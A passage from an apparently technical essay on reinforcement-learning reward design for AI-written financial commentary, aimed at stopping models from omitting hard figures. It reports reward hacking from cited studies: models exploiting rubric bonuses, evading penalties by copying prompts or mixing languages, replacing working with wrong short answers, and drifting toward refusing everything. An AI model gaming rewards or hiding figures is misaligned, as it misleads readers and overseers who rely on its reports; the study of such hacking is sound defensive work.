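The single prompt finds more of the flawed notes than the pipeline and costs about a tenth as much, but it returns only a score, while the pipeline identifies the missing fact. Both miss most omissions, although they do better on the critical ones, finding 39.7% and 58.9% of them respectively.

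Giving a judge the list solves only part of the problem. On a subset of the pairs, the pipeline's list raised discrimination from 0.570 to 0.634 for an ordinary judge that still gave one overall score. A simpler pipeline with a separate verdict on each fact reached 0.786. Averaging those verdicts loses information, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. On the same subset, flagging any note with a missing critical fact found 20.6% of flawed notes, while a cut-off on the average found 7.6% with the same share of false alarms.

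These results come from notes with one planted error, and the thresholds did not carry over to real notes. On 261 notes from commercial products, the false-alarm rate rose to 22.4% for the pipeline and 44.2% for the single prompt. After the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold, it found 32.2% of the notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. The researchers also note that no outside clinicians have confirmed that a doctor would consider the planted omissions documentation failures.

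### A list of required figures

For financial reports, the same remedy would be to list the required figures from the filing before anyone sees a model's report. A program could then look for each figure in the report and compare it with the correct value. This should be easier than checking clinical facts, since a debt ratio has a value and a formula.

An analyst's published commentary would be a poor substitute for the list because it may omit facts. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinicians' notes with the consultations they described and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, most often a missing fact.

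Part of the list can be the same for every company. *FinReporting* (2026) tests a system that extracts core items from the annual accounts of 90 companies in the United States, Japan and China. Financial experts validated the correct values. The paper reports accuracy separately from the share of items filled in, so blank items show up in the results. A standard list would include Northmere's revenue, but probably not its organic growth or its ratio of net debt to adjusted earnings.

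A financial analyst who knows what investors need should choose those company-specific figures. Neither the model nor the developers who want a good score should have the final say. For Northmere, the analyst would add the two figures, specify how to calculate them, and mark them as critical. The analyst would also decide whether stating net debt and adjusted earnings separately earns credit.

These choices need written rules. When Fox and colleagues asked two models to grade the importance of clinical details without a rubric, the models' agreement was only 0.177, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.662 with a written rubric, although the models and details were also different. Human judgement varied too. Of ten facts flagged as critical, a physician on the research team judged one to be critical when grading blind and six after a second look. At least two people should therefore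 grade a financial list independently and record where they disagree.

Developers should track how often each critical figure appears, as well as overall coverage. If a list has 40 figures, a model that always drops the debt ratio loses only 2.5 percentage points of coverage. A separate count would show that the ratio is missing from every report.

The position of a figure also matters. Fox and colleagues' pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes where a fact was missing from its main place but repeated elsewhere, and the single prompt flagged only four. A commentary could likewise describe Northmere's debt as "disciplined" in the relevant paragraph and give the ratio only in a table at the end. A program that searches the whole report would count the figure as present. Whether giving it only in the table is acceptable depends on how investors read the report, so the list should include where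 each critical figure needs to appear.

The list also needs an accuracy check. The pipeline's coverage score reached only 0.661 on added or altered content, lower than the scores of all eight ordinary judges, because an invented statement does not make a note less complete.

### Asking for the missing figures directly

A model that leaves a figure out of a report may still be able to supply it. Developers could check by giving the trained model the same filing again and asking, for example, "What was Northmere's organic growth in the third quarter?" They would ask for each omitted figure several times, then put the same questions to an earlier checkpoint. This test is only a proposal, and no published study has run it on a model trained with a hybrid grader.

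| Earlier checkpoint, asked directly | Trained model, asked directly | Possible explanation for the omission |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Evasion, excessive caution or an editorial choice |
| Right | Wrong or no answer | Lost ability, or a refusal learned in training |
| Wrong | Right | The model learned the calculation but does not use it in reports |
| Wrong | Wrong or no answer | The model probably cannot supply the figure reliably |

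In the closest precedent, Chen, Asai and colleagues forced their trained model to answer short factual questions and found that it had kept its knowledge.

Even without any incentive to be vague, models tend to answer a question more accurately when it is asked directly than when it is part of a longer request. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, put the same factual questions to 16 small models, both separately and in groups of five within a longer request. Almost all were more accurate on the separate questions, and in the longer requests accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact to 30.1% for the fifth. The models answered from memory, and the request asked for every fact explicitly, so the size of the effect may differ for a report based on a filing.

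The earlier checkpoint helps to correct for this, because it has the same advantage on direct questions. For each figure, developers can calculate:

gap = accuracy when asked directly − share of reports that state the figure correctly

Suppose the earlier checkpoint gets organic growth right 70% of the time when asked directly and states it correctly in 65% of its reports, a gap of 5 points. After training, the numbers are 72% and 15%, a gap of 57 points. The wider gap would be strong evidence that the model kept the ability and that its reporting behavior changed. If direct accuracy had instead fallen to 20%, the gap would still be 5 points, and lost ability or learned refusal would be the more likely explanation.

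Training can affect the direct answers too. A policy that has learned to write "solid growth" may give the same answer to a direct question. The prompt should therefore require a number, and developers should count refusals separately from wrong answers. *Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (2025), which asks models about companies' revenue, makes this distinction. In a manual check of 100 answers about 2010, 85 contained a revenue figure.

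A model may give a wrong answer even when it has the information. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three small models. They also trained a simple classifier to judge answers using a model's internal activity. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above all the wrong ones, although the model had never produced it. This may happen less often when the model has been given a filing that contains the answer, but the test can still miss some evasion.

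A large gap doesn't prove evasion either. The model may have dropped the figure to meet the length limit, or because it was right only 72% of the time and errors were heavily penalized. Repeating the test with a longer limit would test the first explanation. To test whether the numeric check caused the change, developers could train a second copy from the same starting point without that check. If only the original run stops stating organic growth, the check is the likely cause.

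### Finding when the change began

Once developers know that reports have changed, they need to find out when, so that they can go back to an earlier checkpoint or correct the reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created training runs in which they knew what the flaw was. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on instruction following and medical questions, using this reward:

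reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer contains a chosen feature, otherwise 0)

The feature was a particular word or phrase, a friendly closing, praise for the answer, or a fixed format. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. The researchers dated the start of hacking to the point where the full reward had diverged from the ordinary score and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most frequent result, which ranged from step 68 to step 478 across runs.

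Features that tended to appear in good answers early in training led to earlier hacking. Most spread quickly once the model had found them, but the fixed format spread more slowly because it was harder for the model to write. Vague phrases are easy to write and common in financial prose, so a model might adopt them quickly. During the first few dozen steps, developers could check whether reports without the debt ratio already receive higher rewards than reports with it.

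Wang and colleagues then built a detector, a language-model agent that reads training logs. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, proposes a possible shortcut, measures how common that shortcut is at different training steps, and narrows the search to the period when the shortcut began to spread.

The best version found hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when the hacking began were off by an average of 20 steps. A general coding agent with the same underlying model was off by 33. A simpler monitor that judged samples from each step in isolation missed three of the six runs, and letting it see the rewards did not help. Checking intermediate steps also mattered. In one development trial, an agent looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints and dated the start of the hacking to step 631,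 although it had begun around step 116.

All six test runs contained hacking, so they don't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm on a healthy run. The shortcuts also all added something visible to the answers, and none left information out, so an agent might find a missing debt ratio harder to notice. Fox and colleagues cite AbsenceBench, a benchmark that gives models an original document and an edited version side by side. Models scored on average 56.9% lower on deletions than on insertions.

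For financial reports, the agent would probably need the list of required figures and a count of how often each one appears at every checkpoint. It could then date the change to the first checkpoint where a critical figure has become much rarer among the highest-scoring reports while the reward has kept rising. As in Wang and colleagues' method, developers would need to try several thresholds, since a figure may disappear gradually over hundreds of steps.

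## Rewards that charge for omission

Developers who find that a model has stopped stating difficult figures can go back to an earlier checkpoint, but training with the same reward would produce the same habit again. They need a reward that penalizes missing figures. Several designs do this, though each gives the policy a new way to score well without informing the reader.

### Rewarding coverage

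The simplest change is to reward coverage as well as precision. Suppose a commentary states *T* figures, *F* of them correct, and should contain *R* required figures. The harmonic mean of precision and coverage, called F1, is:

F1 = 2*F* ÷ (*T* + *R*)

Stating one more required figure, with chance *p* of being right, raises the expected score if

*p* > *F* ÷ (*T* + *R*)

| Figures stated, safest first | Expected F1 | Chance the next figure needs |
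|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.327 | 0.163 |
| and operating margin | 0.551 | 0.276 |
| and yearly growth | 0.708 | 0.354 |
| and organic growth | 0.773 | 0.387 |
| and debt ratio | 0.796 | None left |

Northmere's policy now does best by stating all five figures, because organic growth (0.65) and the debt ratio (0.50) both clear their thresholds.

The threshold is always half the current score, so it never exceeds 0.5. F1 therefore encourages guessing, and the policy should state the debt ratio even if it would be wrong three times in five. Designers who want more caution can give coverage a weight *b*, which changes the reward to (1 + *b*)*F* ÷ (*T* + *bR*) and the threshold to *F* ÷ (*T* + *bR*). With *b* at 0.5, the policy should state organic growth but not the debt ratio, and with *b* at 0.25 it should state neither.

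The designers must also decide what to do with correct figures that are not on the list. There are three obvious choices:

- **Count them as stated but not as correct.** Five copied totals would then cut the full commentary's score from 0.796 to 0.531. But a single useful figure that the analyst forgot to list would also cut it, to 0.724.
- **Ignore them.** Padding earns nothing, but an invented figure outside the list costs nothing.
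- **Check them against the filing for precision, and use the list only for coverage.** Invented figures lose points wherever they appear, but the five totals raise the score to about 0.84.

The third choice seems best for a financial report, since the gain from padding is small and the vague commentary would still score only about 0.71 with the same five totals. The weather-reporting model *Zephyrus-R1* uses something close to the second choice. Its precision score ignores every claim that the reference report neither supports nor contradicts, so a made-up detail on a subject the forecaster did not mention doesn't lower the score.

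### Training runs that rewarded coverage

Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, used F1 as the whole reward when training an 8-billion-parameter model to turn conversations between doctors and patients into clinical notes. Before training, GPT-4o listed the facts in each conversation. It then checked whether the conversation supported each note's claims and whether the note included the conversation's facts. Precision rose from 84.4% to 89.9% and coverage from 64.6% to 69.2%. On a second dataset not used in training, precision rose by 2.2 percentage points and coverage by 4.4.

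This is encouraging for financial commentary, because the model writes from a source that contains the answers. The reward and these results came from the same scoring method, but a separate judge, GPT-5, also preferred the trained model's notes for completeness and brevity. It found little difference in factual accuracy.

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues at Baidu (2025) tested coverage and truthfulness separately. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to answer general questions from memory. One part of the reward compared each answer with a checklist of facts, and the other used a small model to estimate whether each claim was true. The table shows results on LongWiki, a set of questions that call for long answers. Recall here means the number of supported claims relative to a target of 32.

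| Factual part of the reward | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.5% | 66.1% |
| Checklist only | 42.4% | 67.8% |
| Truthfulness only | 72.4% | 36.9% |
| Both, equally weighted | 55.2% | 68.1% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone nearly halved recall on one set of questions. On two other sets, it left recall about the same, while the combined reward raised it. The loss therefore depends on the task, but the truthfulness reward led to lower recall than the combined reward in all three tests.

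The same researchers compared a checklist with a plain count of claims, starting from a different model. Training on precision alone cut recall on LongWiki from 50.3% to 47.2%. Recall rose to 61.6% when they added a reward for the number of claims, and to 66.3% with their own reward, which includes the checklist. Counting claims is similar to the detail term that Chen and colleagues used at Meta and has the same weakness: a copied total earns as much credit as a debt ratio.

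Li, Wang and colleagues built each checklist from the claims in the original model's answers that Wikipedia supported. This method would not work for Northmere, because if the model never stated the debt ratio before training, the ratio would be missing from the checklist. Northmere's checklist has to come from the filing and an analyst.

### Putting a price on silence

F1 penalizes omissions indirectly. A designer can also set the penalty directly by giving one reward for a correct figure, a lower one for a missing figure and the lowest for a wrong one. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested how sensitive models are to the middle reward. They trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Correct answers always earned 1 and wrong ones −1.

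| Reward for "I don't know" | Chance needed to answer | Granite: correct, wrong, declined | Qwen: correct, wrong, declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49%, 51%, 0% | 61%, 39%, 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46%, 46%, 7% | 60%, 33%, 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15%, 6%, 78% | 56%, 27%, 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0%, 0%, 100% | 48%, 10%, 41% |

Granite's behaviour changed abruptly between refusal rewards of −0.25 and 0. It answered 46.8% of the questions correctly at first, so when refusing scored 0, answering everything lost slightly more than it gained. Che and colleagues found that a policy can drift towards refusing everything under this condition. Qwen started at 67.5%, a little above the highest threshold in the table, and kept answering most questions. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little, but Granite's shift is far too large to be noise.

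The starting model matters as much as the penalty for declining to answer. On open-ended maths problems where declining scored −0.25, Granite never declined, apparently because it had so rarely said "I don't know" before training. Jha and colleagues taught another copy to say it before reinforcement learning, using questions the original model had got wrong. With the same penalty, that copy declined 81% of the problems and answered only 9% correctly. A model trained on financial prose already writes vague phrases like "solid growth", so it is probably more like the copy that was taught to say "I don't know".

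For a commentary, suppose a correct required figure earns 1, a missing one loses *m* and a wrong one loses *L*. Stating the figure pays if

*p* > (*L* − *m*) ÷ (1 + *L*)

With *L* at 2, a penalty of 0.5 for omitting a figure lowers the threshold from 0.67 to 0.50, so Northmere's policy states organic growth and expects the same reward whether it states or omits the debt ratio. Designers can set the penalty for a chosen threshold *t* using *m* = *L* − *t*(1 + *L*). If *L* is 2 and they want the policy to state a figure whenever it is at least 60% likely to be right, the penalty should be 0.2.

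The charge must apply to "solid growth" as well as to complete silence, or the policy will simply use the phrase. A fourth price could reward the careful analyst's solution of giving net debt and adjusted earnings separately:

| What the commentary contains | Reward |
|---|---|
| The correct figure | 1 |
| The correct inputs, without the result | 0.1 |
| Nothing, or a vague phrase | −0.25 |
| A wrong figure | −1 |

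With these reward values, stating the result earns more on average than giving its inputs when the chance of being right exceeds 0.55. The policy should therefore state organic growth and give the two inputs for the debt ratio. A weak policy could replace every difficult ratio with a list of raw inputs, so the fourth value has to stay low.

### Assuming the worst of silence

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately studied when a seller no longer benefits from withholding information. The seller they analysed knows the quality of a product, can prove it to buyers at no cost, and may keep quiet but cannot lie.

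Suppose five sellers have goods worth $1, $2, $3, $4 and $5. If they all keep quiet, buyers will pay the average, $3. The sellers of the $4 and $5 goods then do better by proving what their goods are worth. The remaining goods are worth $2 on average, so the seller of the $3 good does the same. That lowers the average to $1.50, and the $2 seller follows. Only the seller of the worst good has nothing to gain from disclosure, so buyers are right to assume that anyone who stays silent has the worst good.

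A grader can make the same assumption by treating a missing required figure as a bad one. Scoring a missing range as though it were very wide does this for forecasts. But the argument depends on what buyers know, and a grader needs equivalent knowledge:

- that the figure belongs in the report, which requires a list
- that the policy could have obtained it from the filing and its tools
- what the correct value is
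- that "solid growth" counts as silence

The second condition matters when the filing gives no way to calculate organic growth, or when a data service failed, because omitting the figure is then no evidence of evasion. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) deals with a similar problem in AI-written medical notes. It labels each fact in the clinician's own note according to whether the recorded conversation supports it, and reports coverage separately for the two groups. A financial grader could likewise penalize omissions only when the supplied material supports the missing figure. It should use the list and the tool logs to decide which figures are exempt, because a model could otherwise avoid the penalty by writing that a figure was "not disclosed".

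The comparison fails in one important respect, because Grossman and Milgrom's seller cannot lie, while a policy can state a wrong figure. If the grader penalized a missing figure as much as a wrong one, the threshold would fall to zero and the policy should guess every time. The penalty for omitting a figure therefore has to be smaller than the penalty for an error, as it usually was in Goyal's citation project.

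### Combining the numeric check and the judge

Even a good numeric reward can lose its effect when the grader combines it with a judge's score. Suppose the judge gives the precise Northmere commentary 0.80 and the vague one 0.95 because it reads more smoothly. With F1 as the numeric score, three ways of combining the two give these expected rewards:

| Combination | Precise commentary | Vague commentary |
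|---|---|---|
| Average of the two scores | 0.798 | 0.829 |
| Product of the two scores | 0.637 | 0.672 |
| Average, with the judge's score counted only if at least four required figures are correct | 0.695 | 0.354 |

The vague commentary gets the higher reward under both averaging and multiplying, because its numeric score is not much lower than the precise one's. The third rule is a gate that requires at least four correct figures. The precise commentary has a 74% chance of passing, while the vague one cannot pass because it states only three figures.

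Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, explain why adding rewards can fail even when each one is reasonable. They analyse a simplified policy that can pursue either a difficult main goal or an easier secondary one. If the combined reward treats the two goals alike and gives credit for achieving just one, the policy's average GRPO updates lead it to the easier goal, even if it initially favours the main one.

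They then trained models on maths problems with one reward for correct answers and another for short ones. When they added the two rewards together, one small model replaced its working with a wrong eight-token answer. A larger model solved 58.1% of problems within four attempts when they rewarded brevity only in correct answers, compared with 22.0% when they added the rewards. Its answers under the conditional reward were also 44% shorter than those from a model trained on correctness alone. When the rewards were added, giving brevity less weight delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

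Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *GDPO* that a model often concentrates on the easier reward, however the two are weighted. They found it works better to give the easier reward only once the harder one reaches a threshold. For a model that writes about finance, the reward for pleasing prose is probably the easier one.

How well a gate works depends on its condition. If the designers used plain precision and required every stated figure to be correct, the vague commentary would pass 84% of the time and the precise one 27%. The floor also matters, because lowering it from four figures to three would raise the vague commentary's expected reward to 0.752, close to the precise one's 0.785.

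A gate that almost never opens has the opposite problem. If a policy had a 1% chance of reaching the floor on a difficult filing, about 92% of groups of eight reports would contain none that passed, and the policy would learn nothing from the judge's score in those groups. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a gate that stopped a model from raising its reward while its answers got worse. The gate worked because the correctness score gave partial credit, so a useful share of answers passed. For harder tasks, the guide recommends supervised training first, more partial credit, or starting with easier examples.

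Multiplying scores can work when one of them falls sharply for a bad answer. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trains models on a program's correctness check and a second model's score for how closely answers resemble human ones. Adding and multiplying the two scores gave similar results for fixing bugs. On a coding task where cheating was easy, multiplying did much better, because the second model could detect a cheating answer and bring the whole reward close to zero. Multiplying doesn't protect against vague writing in this way if the judge gives high scores to phrases like "a disciplined approach to its balance sheet".

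Multiplying rewards can also be too strict for long texts. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Refuse to Richness* that one unsupported sentence should not cancel all the credit for coverage. They say multiplied rewards did worse on unfamiliar tasks, but their results table does not include a multiplied reward.

A gentler option is to use the judge only to rank equally accurate reports. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) did this for maths in *Hybrid Reinforcement*. A checker scored correct answers close to 1 and wrong ones close to 0, and a second model's rating adjusted each score slightly. On problems whose answers are hard to check automatically, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 66.3%, compared with 57.1% when trained with the checker alone and 54.6% with the second model alone.

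For Northmere, the number of correct figures could set the main score, and the judge could add or subtract up to 0.05. But if all eight reports in a group had the same number of correct figures, GRPO would divide the small differences in the judge's scores by a very small standard deviation, turning them into full-sized advantages. The update would then depend only on the judge's scores, which might be higher for reports that left out the hard figures.

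### Writing the rubric

A rubric can also penalize omission if its criteria specify each figure and its allowed error, as in "states organic growth of 3.1%, within 0.1 percentage points". The reason for the growth should be a separate criterion, so that a judge cannot credit the figure when the commentary gives only the reason.

Giving required points priority can also help. In Wang, Yang and colleagues' rubrics, required points are worth up to 0.8, and optional points can add at most 0.2, only if the answer covers every required point. A commentary with four of Northmere's five figures would score 0.64, however well it discussed demand.

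Negative criteria deduct points for something unwanted. *Herculean* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, uses them to penalize active errors in reports, and gives a missing report 0. A missing figure is not an active error, so to penalize omissions, a financial rubric would need a criterion such as "describes growth or debt without a figure, although the filing supports one".

Suppose the numeric check uses plain precision, the judge has equal weight, and the rubric gives the vague commentary full credit for discussing organic growth and debt. The vague version then scores 0.147 higher on the numeric check. Deducting 0.1 from its judge score for each of its two vague phrases puts the precise version ahead if the judge detects the phrases at least 74% of the time. The policy could avoid the deduction by leaving out the subject altogether, so the rubric still needs to give credit for covering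 it. The policy could also write that growth was "solid in three of four divisions", which contains numbers but not the growth rate.

Rubric Dropout, a method from Yang and colleagues, makes any single criterion harder to exploit. At each training step, it removes a random part of the rubric and scores every answer in the group on the rest. The table shows average results late in training for models with 8 billion parameters. Each pair gives the stronger judge's score, followed by the share of criteria that the training judge passed and the stronger judge rejected.

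| Criteria removed | Medicine: stronger judge's score, wrongly passed | Science: stronger judge's score, wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2%, 40.4% | 50.4%, 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2%, 38.9% | 56.8%, 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1%, 37.2% | 57.4%, 29.5% |

The method slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half of the criteria removed, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. The gains were largest on criteria that required substance, such as scientific comparisons, where the pass rate rose from 41.9% to 55.9%. Removing similar criteria together worked even better, because otherwise a near-copy of a removed criterion could keep rewarding the same shortcut. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers worked slightly worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. Yang and colleagues ran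 each setting only once.

Dropout does not make a weak criterion stricter, and it could remove the criteria that require the hard figures. If five of a rubric's ten criteria were dropped at random at each training step, the ones for organic growth and debt would both be missing in 22% of steps. Designers could avoid this by applying dropout only to criteria about style and discussion, and checking the required figures at every step.

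### Adding penalties one at a time

Developers often discover exploits only during training, and add a penalty for each. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe this process for INS-S1, an insurance model built at the Chinese company Ant Group, in *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control*.

| Version | Penalty added | What the model did next |
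|---|---|---|
| 1 | Content that the source does not support | Copied the prompt word for word |
| 2 | Long stretches of copied text | Mixed Chinese and English, which got past the check for copying |
| 3 | Mixed languages | Repeated the same sentence patterns |
| 4 | Repetitive patterns | No further exploit reported |

The finished 32-billion-parameter model had a hallucination rate of 0.6%, compared with 2.8% for the model it was built from. Zhu and colleagues do not report separate results for the four versions, so the contribution of each penalty is unknown. The hallucination test measures whether the source supports a summary, so a vague summary passes easily. In a trial on real customer questions, a larger INS-S1 model wrote answers about as long as a comparison model's, but they could still have left out important facts.

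A financial model might similarly respond to a penalty for missing figures by putting all five in a table and keeping the prose vague. If vague prose were then penalized too, the model could repeat the same figures in every paragraph. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) subtracts points when a judge finds an answer less relevant or less dense than a reference, which could discourage such repetition. Each penalty blocks one workaround but leaves the existing incentives in place, so it makes sense to correct the numeric reward first and use penalties for the problems that remain.

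### Whether invented figures come back

One objection to penalizing omission is that it will teach models to invent figures again. The experiment by Wang, Yang and colleagues tests this most directly. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO, varying only the reward, and tested it on several kinds of questions, including some about supplied documents. The table gives the results for the document questions, averaged over two judges.

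| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Coverage of the rubric | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44% | 60% | 9.5 |
| Support only | 81% | 43% | 4.6 |
| Coverage only | 25% | 85% | 28.4 |
| Half support, half coverage | 61% | 72% | 13.8 |

Rewarding coverage alone produced more answers with unsupported sentences. Much of the increase came from length, since an answer with 28 factual sentences had three times as many chances to contain an error as the shorter answers did before. If errors were independent, the error rate per sentence would have fallen from about 8% to 5%, but the number of errors per answer would have risen from about 0.8 to 1.4.

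Training with the combined reward produced answers that covered more of the rubric than the original model's and were more often free of unsupported sentences. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern on these questions. Fabrication is therefore a risk when the penalty for errors is set too low relative to the penalty for omission.

No pair of penalties can make an unreliable figure reliable, however. The policy has a 50% chance of getting Northmere's debt ratio right, so it must either omit the ratio or be wrong in half of the commentaries that state it. Giving the policy a tool for the calculation, as Hall and Eiers did for loan agreements, would help more. If the policy were 95% accurate on each of Northmere's five figures, it would do best by stating all five under F1 or any of the penalties used here.
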